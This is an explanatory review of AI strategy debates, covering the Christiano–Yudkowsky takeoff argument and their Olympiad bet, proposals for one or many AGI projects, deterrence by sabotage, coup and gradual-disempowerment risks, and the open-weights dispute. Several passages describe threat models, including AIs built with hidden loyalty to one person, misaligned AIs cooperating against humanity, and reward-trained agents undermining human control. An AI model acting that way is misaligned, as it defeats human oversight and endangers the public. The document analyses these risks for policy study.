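In one exchange, Christiano asked why an AI civilization working by itself would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal. Yudkowsky said this felt like being asked to predict "the impact on global warming at the Homo erectus level". Christiano replied that he understood neither the objection nor the comparison, and that AI systems improve gradually on measures such as how long a task takes them. Yudkowsky returned to what he felt sure of, that at some high enough level "things go whooosh". Christiano answered that making further AI progress without human help is also a task, and that he expected AI to get continuously better at it.

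A reader of the transcript noticed that both could be right, since growth can be explosive and still continuous, as in the sequence of halving doubling times above. The two lacked a mathematical model with both features. Christiano replied with a more exact version of his claim. He said that when AI takes over the work of improving AI from people, it should be improving at about the pace people had managed, because if it were much faster it would have taken over earlier. He thought Yudkowsky's remark had missed the point, but he agreed that some numbers would have helped, and said he had been trying to get Yudkowsky to describe such a model. Another reader suggested a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h, and once the part is in, it accelerates to 100. In this analogy, Christiano wants to know when it will be moving at 20 km/h, and Yudkowsky can only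 answer "on the way to 100". A third reader took Christiano's side on the history, pointing out that the earliest steam engines were inefficient pumps and that engineers needed a long time to make one that could move its own weight.

They also misjudged each other's forecasts. Yudkowsky listed three outcomes he thought were more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and world output doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano accepted only the third as his view; he disowned the first and did not expect the second until after people had dealt with the danger from misaligned AI. On another occasion Yudkowsky took Christiano to be assuming a world without secrets, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of valuable truths that few people know, so that everyone would see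 the path to AGI and invest in it. Yudkowsky thought the failure to prepare for Covid-19 plainly showed that the world was not like that. Christiano was making a weaker claim, that in fields with a lot of money and effort, most progress is gradual by most measures, and startups that leap ahead account for a small share of it.

In November, Christiano suggested that the biggest misunderstanding might be about what Yudkowsky thought Christiano believed. His probabilities support this. Although he argued for gradual progress, he gave about 30% to a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky described.

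### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would show who was right, because their views differed most about events near the end of the process. Christiano offered a bet about rapid growth, which Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. He admitted that this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the world ended. They also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk too, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

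Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up betting on mathematics, partly by accident. Yudkowsky had written that he would not be surprised if AI began solving theorem-proving problems in 2023 and then met the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. The challenge is to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. A commenter told him that Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky answered that his own probability was at least 16%. By his own description, he got there by looking at a Metaculus forecast, thinking "lol wut", and doubling it.

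Christiano at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach and put the probability below 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He later explained on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had overestimated how hard the tasks were for machines, as people often do in a field they know well. He had revised his estimate within a week and without seeing any new AI progress, so he thought the revision had little to do with forecasting AI.

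### The terms

Christiano published the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win the bet if an AI built before the contest could earn gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits. They staked no money, but the loser would give up some credibility, which Christiano measured in bits.

| Event at one of the 2022–2025 contests | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
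|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no figure |
| An AI wins bronze or silver | about 20%, as a rough guess | no figure |

Yudkowsky originally said "at least" 16%, and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure so that he could earn more credit. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the number as a flat 16%. The sixth problem would normally count as the hardest. The third would count instead if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, because Christiano thought machines could often solve geometry problems and some algebra problems mechanically.

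Christiano added detail to the terms before the 2025 contest. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but only complete solutions counted. It had 4.5 hours on each of the two days. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or run a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Christiano also addressed a discrepancy in the original exchange, in which Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano had referred to the contest itself. He said he would have given a probability of 10% if AI companies had until December to attempt the 2025 problems.

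### July 2025

The discrepancy turned out not to matter. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the conditions as two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google had reached the same score by solving the same five problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so both systems reached 35 without the partial credit that Christiano had banned. According to a commenter on the original post, the prediction market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

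Neither company's system solved problem 6. Christiano had considered this case in 2022, when he wrote that winning gold without solving the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction, but by less.

The size of the surprise is debatable. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that a score of 35 was just enough for gold, that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. By that account, the medal depended a good deal on which problems the organizers happened to choose. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck from the start, because he thought a machine that could solve only mechanical problems would win gold in 10% to 20% of years, and the bet gave it several tries. But he did not use luck as an excuse, and even before the 2025 contest he wrote that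 public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

### What the result is worth

Bayes' rule says how much the outcome should change anyone's mind. Multiply the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave to what happened:

odds after = odds before × (0.16 / 0.08) = odds before × 2

Someone who thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally reliable starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or 67%. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's view 20% starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 1 to 2, or 33%. Doubling the odds takes one bit of evidence, the amount Christiano had promised. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favor, which is roughly an eighth of a bit and would have moved even odds to about 52%. If we use Christiano's 10% for the looser version of the bet, the ratio for the gold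 result falls from 2 to 1.6, and 50% becomes 62%.

Going from even odds to more than 99% would take seven independent results as favorable as this one. Christiano wrote that updating this way is slow and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

Even one bit may be too much. A commenter argued that neither man had put much work into the question, and proposed a ratio of about 1.05, which would turn 50% into 51%. Christiano largely agreed and moved his talk of doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. Each man had thought for a few hours about a subject he had never worked in, and how well he did is only loosely connected to how well he understands takeoff. One commenter on the post gave 30%, so the result favors that person over Yudkowsky by almost as much as it favors Yudkowsky over Christiano, though no one knew what the commenter thought about takeoff. The Metaculus forecasters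 gave 8% and did exactly as badly as Christiano.

Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would affect his view of takeoff. He expected to raise his probability of what he called a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The first change implies that he considered a gold medal about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard. Combined with his overall 8% estimate for a gold medal, that gives a probability of about 13% if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% if it wasn't. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on how much engineering effort people choose to put in than on steady increases in model size.

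But he also listed what the bet would not test. He expected continuity in crowded fields, and people had invested little in theorem proving. It also had almost no trend to extrapolate and little economic importance. Progress was faster than he expected, but it still fit his principle that a slightly worse version comes first, because Google DeepMind had announced silver-medal performance in July 2024, a year before the gold. When the result came in, one reader of the old post said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

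### Christiano in 2026

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, where he had once led alignment research. The foundation announced that he would sit on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of permanently losing control of AI in the very near term, and put it at 4% over one year and 15% over three.

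Two months later he was more worried. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He meant AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have little chance of controlling. He called the risk of an AI takeover within the year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. According to Patel's summary, he wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models' weights and research secrets. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes the request more narrowly, as a pause on certain kinds of algorithmic progress.

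The case for the pause depends on the risk of theft. If a company reached superintelligence and then wanted to hold it back, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it. In Patel's account, the thief would probably be China, and after a theft the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Good security would preserve the option of stopping later.

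Christiano attributes his change of view to the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. His September statement mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the Olympiad. In it he argues that AI may fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that six months of such research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He also cites recent incidents as public evidence that training AI agents to collect reward can lead them to undermine human control. In November he added that AI development was already increasingly automated. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) places the new forecasts among the reactions to a November report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He reviewed the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* and judged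 that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

That seems right, so Christiano has not conceded the original argument. He always expected runaway growth once AI could do AI research, but he used to think it was further off. He also said that mediocre self-improvers would come first, and AI systems that help with research but can't run it fit that description. His 2018 definition, however, may count against him. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year, no complete four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would count as fast. Yudkowsky would also have been right that the economic statistics gave little warning.

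### How close the two strategies are now

Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. In a 2025 book with MIRI president Nate Soares, he argued that anyone who builds it with present methods will cause human extinction, and called for an international treaty to prevent this, including controls on computing hardware. MIRI still argues for a treaty, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

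Both men now want people to stop some frontier work before superintelligence exists, though Christiano's position has changed more than Yudkowsky's. A few companies could begin Christiano's pause on their own, and it would end once their security was good enough. Yudkowsky's ban depends on states and would last until people know how to make superintelligence safe. Christiano joined a company's board to improve its decisions from within, but like Yudkowsky, he believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require domestic and international coordination.

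Christiano and Yudkowsky moved closer to agreement but did not settle whether progress is gradual or sudden, and Christiano's present argument hardly depends on the answer. If AI might go from automated research to superintelligence in six months, companies have too little time to improve their security, whether capability rises smoothly or jumps. The decision to pause now depends mainly on the length and date of the takeoff, and Christiano's estimate of the date has changed a lot.

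The older disagreement still affects what should happen after a pause. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. That requires systems good enough to do alignment research but not yet able to overpower the people checking their work. Such systems could exist if progress is gradual, as Christiano expects. In Yudkowsky's view, AI may improve little until someone adds a missing component, and then pass through this intermediate stage too quickly for people to get much use out of it.

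## One leading AI project or many

If AI could quickly go from useful to uncontrollable, much depends on who is running it at that moment and whether anyone else can stop them. In 2024 and 2025, several groups published plans that depend on the answers to these questions. One group wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. Others expected such a race to provoke sabotage, or to give whoever ran the winning project control of a country.

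### The case for one national project

The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The report defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which many researchers would call superintelligence. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which confers national priority. This single national effort could involve more than one laboratory.

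The commission argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that favor the first mover, will shift the balance of power in its favor and profit far into the century. The commission's recommendation includes no estimate of how fast AI would improve after AGI or how long the winner would stay ahead. Readers have to infer that the lead would last, because the United States would gain at most a year if China could catch up in that time. When Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the program, about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. His answer doesn't address the possibility that neither government could control it.

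Whether a lead lasts depends partly on how AI projects grow. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that if every project grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, a small lead widens. Suppose, for illustration, that two projects each grow at a rate proportional to the square of their current capability, and that one starts 10% ahead. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as capable. In Buterin's worst case, one project makes a sudden leap first and then finds all the later improvements before anyone else. Winning a race therefore brings the most lasting advantage when progress is explosive, which is also when the winner has the least time to check what it has built.

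### Why a rival might sabotage it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would not let such a project finish. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They imagine the commission's project as a compound in the desert, which satellites could easily find and where many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. In its place they propose deterrence through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

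1. A state prepares to hand all its AI research over to AI systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.
2. Rival states consider how the project might end. If it loses control of its AI, they are in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, they are at the mercy of the state that owns it. Either way, they are better off stopping it.
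3. They learn about the project through espionage. At most companies, an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let them in.
4. They damage the project, starting with the quietest means. Hackers or insiders can spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints. If that fails, the rivals can attack the data center's cooling or power, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
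5. The first state foresees all this and holds back, or accepts inspections to show that its data centers are doing something harmless.

The threat works only while data centers remain vulnerable. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to leave data centers vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also recommend that AI companies have enough security to keep out well-financed terrorists, but not enough to stop the top-priority efforts of the most capable states. Christiano's proposed pause, by contrast, needs security that could stop a state such as China.

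Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an unmistakable act, the launch of a weapon. Machines take over AI research from people gradually, so it is harder to say when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states publish the steps they would take to escalate and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also note that training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a state might also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate.

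They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think that if AI makes countries richer and relations improve, several states could jointly supervise a slow version of the process in which AI improves AI, and negotiate how to share the benefits.

### What merging the companies would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western governments merged their countries' AGI efforts. It tentatively concludes that merging them would probably do more harm than good, but puts more emphasis on how uncertain the question is.

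A merger would remove the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety to beat each other. But separate companies also compete to look responsible, publish safety research and examine each other's systems, and regulation could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's AI chips might give the United States a longer lead, so it could go slowly at the most dangerous stage. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

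A merged project might also progress more slowly than separate ones, because of bureaucracy and because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. One commenter on the essay thought this was the most important consideration and that Forethought had missed it. Anyone who wants to slow AI down would see it as a reason to merge, but the commission would see it as a drawback.

The effect on security is also mixed. The government could guard one project more closely than several, but that project would attract more determined thieves. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more employees and buildings to protect.

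Some people who favor merging AI projects say a merger will happen anyway, so the best course is to design it well. Forethought disagrees that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but two projects can split the revenue and both make money if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can also get what they need through contracts. The more serious possibility is that one company automates AI research first and leaves the others behind. To prevent this, regulators could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

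### Who would control a single project

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, a leader may no longer need anyone's consent. The leader could make the AI systems loyal to one person, either openly or secretly. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack armies or plan a campaign for power. They might need to control only part of the military, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

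These dangers combine in one of the report's scenarios, where the US government puts all advanced AI development under one director. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later generation of AI. The military buys its drones, tanks and communications from the project, and nobody outside it has AI good enough to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House.

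Forethought says that the risk of a coup would be serious with several competing companies and significantly higher with a single project. It advises governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other dangers, and to protect any central project against coups. For example, it says the military should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should be able to direct enough of it to seize power.

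Supporters of a single project can reply that it makes coordination easier. Inspectors would have one project to watch, and a pause would need only one decision. One commenter compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some dangerous systems. If each project had an independent 10% chance of building an AI that took over the world, the total risk would be 10% with one project and 27% with three.

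That calculation assumes that one hostile AI could defeat everyone else, including the other companies' AI systems. If the others could contain it, additional projects would add protection as well as risk. Similarly, adding companies gives more executives the chance to stage a coup, but it also leaves more independent organizations able to expose or resist one. Forethought doubts that rules within a single project could provide the same check, because nothing obvious would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

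Some designs fall between one project and many. A central body could approve the training of much more capable models while several companies kept building them. Or a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing and let private companies adapt and sell the results. Forethought suggests both, and thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

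### What competition leaves unsolved

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a coup or an AI that plots against people. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and pay for labor made up about 60% of output for over a century. If AI does the work, most people lose their main income and businesses have less reason to serve them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

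Competition drives this process. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and each company uses its growing wealth to influence the laws and attitudes that might have restrained it. The economy could grow quickly throughout, and people might live well on investments or government payments while losing their say in what the economy was for. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence, find ways to protect it, and study how large numbers of AI systems and institutions interact. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

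Dividing AI among more companies wouldn't solve this problem, because each company would face the same pressures. Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't be enough either. This argument and the report on coups share the premise that people have power partly because others need their work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Chip factories and power grids depend on functioning states and markets, so a severe enough breakdown might stop AI as well. The objection is strongest against accounts in which society collapses. It is weaker against the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the economy there may keep working very well for machines.

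### Whether everyone else keeps up

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that the AI 2027 scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others rests on a hidden assumption that everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes while the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly. In the version that ends badly, the leading AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, even though medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

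He roughly estimates that better air quality could cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring that number down to about one or less, and outbreaks would stop growing. For computer security, he expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it. Against manipulation, he wants people to have their own AI that is only slightly weaker than the one trying to persuade them. Even if defenses only made an attack likely to fail in part, they might deter an AI that already had a great deal to lose.

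In Buterin's view, people can resist a leading AI only if it does not control every local security force, cannot hack all the defenses at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He regards a single dominant project as dangerous, even if its owners mean well, because it removes the means of resisting a system that turns out to be misaligned. He still favors slowing the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

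Kokotajlo replied that power would probably be too concentrated by then. He expected the leading companies to absorb, join or crush their competitors, and thought a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making it trustworthy would set the company back by more than three months. He also pointed out that a country like France could protect its power grid from hackers and still lose to an army of robots.

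Davidson answered that six months is short compared with the years it would take to build factories and armies on that scale. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, raised a separate concern that several misaligned AI systems might cooperate against humanity and divide what they won. Davidson thought one of them might do better by betraying the others to people in return for a reward. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth.

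### The assumptions side by side

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team, compares possible responses to AI instead of assuming one. In the Light-Touch scenario, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. In Threat of Sabotage, states hold each other back much as they would under MAIM. Barnett and Scher favor Off Switch and Halt, in which countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and then agree to use them.

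| Proposal | Assumed speed | Assumed powers | Danger put first | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Not stated | Two rivals, one of which wins | China takes the lead | A national program to reach AGI first |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Possibly a decade of progress in a year | Several states that can sabotage each other | War or loss of control after a bid for dominance | Deter such bids, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, compete economically |
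| Forethought on merging projects | No single speed | One or several Western projects, plus China | A few people gain too much power | Improve both arrangements instead of pushing for a merger |
| Forethought on coups | Possibly years of progress in months | Any number, though one is most dangerous | A few people seize power | Share access, check for hidden loyalties, avoid a single project if possible |
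| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | Many companies and states | Slow loss of human influence | Measure and protect human influence |
| Buterin | Fast for the sake of argument, though he expects slower | Several, if technology spreads | Takeover by an AI without rivals | Spread defensive technology and slow superintelligence |
| Barnett and Scher | Superhuman AI soon | Varies by scenario | Human extinction | Build the means to halt AI and prepare treaties |

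These works differ in how openly they state their assumptions. Forethought lists seven ways its guess about mergers could be wrong, and its report on coups names the assumptions its argument doesn't need, including any about the number of projects. Kulveit and colleagues say at the start that they are considering gradual change. Buterin says he expects slower progress than in the scenario he criticizes and that his arguments are stronger if he is right. Hendrycks and colleagues explain their mechanism in detail but present the ease of sabotage as a fact about the world today, although their whole plan depends on sabotage staying easy. The commission leaves the most unstated.

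### Changing one assumption at a time

If getting from AGI to superintelligence took ten years, China would have time to copy an American breakthrough, so the commission's program might bring commercial benefits but probably not lasting dominance. Rival states would have plenty of time to sabotage a project, but less reason to panic about one. Some of the coup risk would shrink, because competitors could catch up before anyone exploited exclusive access to the best AI. The danger from obedient robot soldiers would remain, since it depends on how far a military automates. The argument about gradual disempowerment would be unaffected.

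If the same step took two weeks, deterrence would be less likely to work, because a rival that waited for proof would be too late and would have to attack on suspicion. There would be no time to install Buterin's filters and sensors, and a halt would be possible only if governments had already built the off switch.

Forethought says it could change its mind if China lacked the chips to keep up, because a merger might then lengthen the American lead and reduce racing. Deterrence could still work in that case, since a state can hack or bomb a data center without advanced AI of its own. But more rivals would make deterrence less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect an attack if any one rival finds it unacceptable. If five rivals each had an independent 20% chance of attacking, the project would have a 33% chance of avoiding attack.

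The commission's recommendation depends most on whether people can control AGI once they have it. If they can, winning the race might give the United States what the commission wants, but otherwise the winner may itself cause the catastrophe. The threat of sabotage remains either way, because China would also fear an American superintelligence that obeyed its owners. The risk of a coup remains too, because AI that reliably obeyed its owner could help that person seize power, and according to Forethought, a deceptive AI might help with a coup and later take power for itself. Solving alignment would remove a major reason Barnett and Scher give for a halt, but they also worry about terrorism, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule.

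People who disagree about whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage sometimes still give similar advice about centralization. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers often have the advantage, because engineered diseases can spread before anyone develops a cure and operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unpatched for years. Buterin thinks defenders can win if they have similar technology. Both reject a single dominant project, though they disagree about who else should have powerful AI, including whether open weights are too dangerous. Kokotajlo also rejected much of Buterin's optimism about defense, but he agreed that one dominant AI is not the only path forward and said he wanted countries to govern AGI together.

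By December 2026 the United States had no public program to merge its leading AI companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still competing. The federal government had gained more influence over when they release their strongest models and had begun talks with China about AI. This was more involvement than a light-touch policy implies, but far less than a national project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the possibility of several governments developing AGI together, though it describes most of the work as unfinished, with no plans to continue it. Such a project might reduce the fear that leads states to sabotage each other, but it would still need safeguards that its leaders could not switch off.

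## Releasing or withholding model weights

Nick Bostrom knew of no academic work on whether AI developers should share what they build when he wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible. Most of his reasoning also applies to model weights, which the later dispute has been about. He reached different conclusions about openness for the near future and the long run.

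### Openness early and late

Bostrom favored almost any increase in openness for its short-term effects. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it lets more people use it. Later, companies might do less research if they couldn't profit from keeping the results secret. He still guessed that a developer who chose to share more would speed up progress and do more good than harm.

Bostrom wrote that people have to solve two problems in the long run: how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend (the control problem), and how to get whoever controls it to serve the common good (the political problem). He worried most that openness would narrow the gap between the leading developers in the last stage of the race. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead must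 skip it or fall behind. Developers face the same choice if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

Openness makes it less likely that one developer keeps all the benefits of AI, which was a stated reason for founding OpenAI. But who gains influence depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, sharing algorithms favors those who already own the computers, mainly rich companies and governments. If computers are plentiful and one last idea sets off an intelligence explosion, sharing everything else makes it easier for a small group to win by finding that idea. Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because labs that use the same published code may all copy the same flaw.

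He noted that the best policy might change over time. Information published years before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then, so a project could start open and close later. But a project that can stop sharing has not really promised anyone a share of advanced AI. OpenAI later kept the weights of its strongest models private. People's values matter too. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has an extra reason to want openness if it speeds progress.

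### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but they disagreed about open models. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. In October 2023 he wrote on X that if campaigns about AI danger succeeded, they would lead to a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would come through gradual progress rather than a single event. He also expected good AI systems to defeat bad ones, much as police deal with criminals. LeCun stated his assumptions about both the speed of AI progress and the concentration of power, but he said less about what would happen if a dangerous ability spread before defenders could respond.

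The two sides argued over a specific proposal, California's SB 1047. According to TIME, the bill would have required companies training large-scale models to test them rigorously for dangerous capabilities. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. On August 7, 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They forecast when the danger could begin but gave no view on how long a takeoff would last or how many companies would be near the front.

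Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor the same day (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and she expected developers to stop releasing open models if the law made them liable for other people's misuse. She also objected that developers would need a "kill switch", which would deter anyone from building a product on their models. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to critics that this duty applied only to models still under the developer's control. Part of the dispute was therefore about what the bill required, which no forecast could have settled.

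Bengio said he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was always good. He cited an open model that nobody could now withdraw, even though people were violating its terms of use to generate child sexual abuse images on a huge scale. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable. Employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", which was again a claim about timing.

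Opponents talked more about competition. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities launched by Meta and IBM, warned that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Both arguments rest on the assumptions that open models spread power and that spreading it is good. Neither covers how dangerous future models might be or how fast they would improve.

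A week earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, had recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the government monitor open models without restricting them for the time being. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future models. But waiting for evidence relies on an assumption about takeoff speed. Nobody can recall published weights, so monitoring works only if the first worrying models do limited harm and the government has time to act before much worse ones follow.

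Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had campaigned against the bill, wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

### How to measure the risk a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the method in six steps.

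1. Specify the threat. A criminal gang downloads a model, uses it to find a flaw in hospital software and demands a ransom.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Gangs already attack hospitals with ordinary tools.
3. Examine the existing defenses, such as software updates and backups.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The gang would have to do better with the open model than with a search engine, existing hacking tools or a closed model.
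5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. The software's maker might use the same model to find the flaw first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis.

Kapoor and his co-authors used these steps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. The studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. For example, one researcher might show that a model gives dangerous instructions, while another shows that the same instructions are easy to find online. Both can be right, because the first finding concerns what the model can do and the second concerns what people could do without it. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and his co-authors found too little research to tell how much risk open models added. In two preliminary analyses, they judged the added risk low for finding software flaws and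 considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

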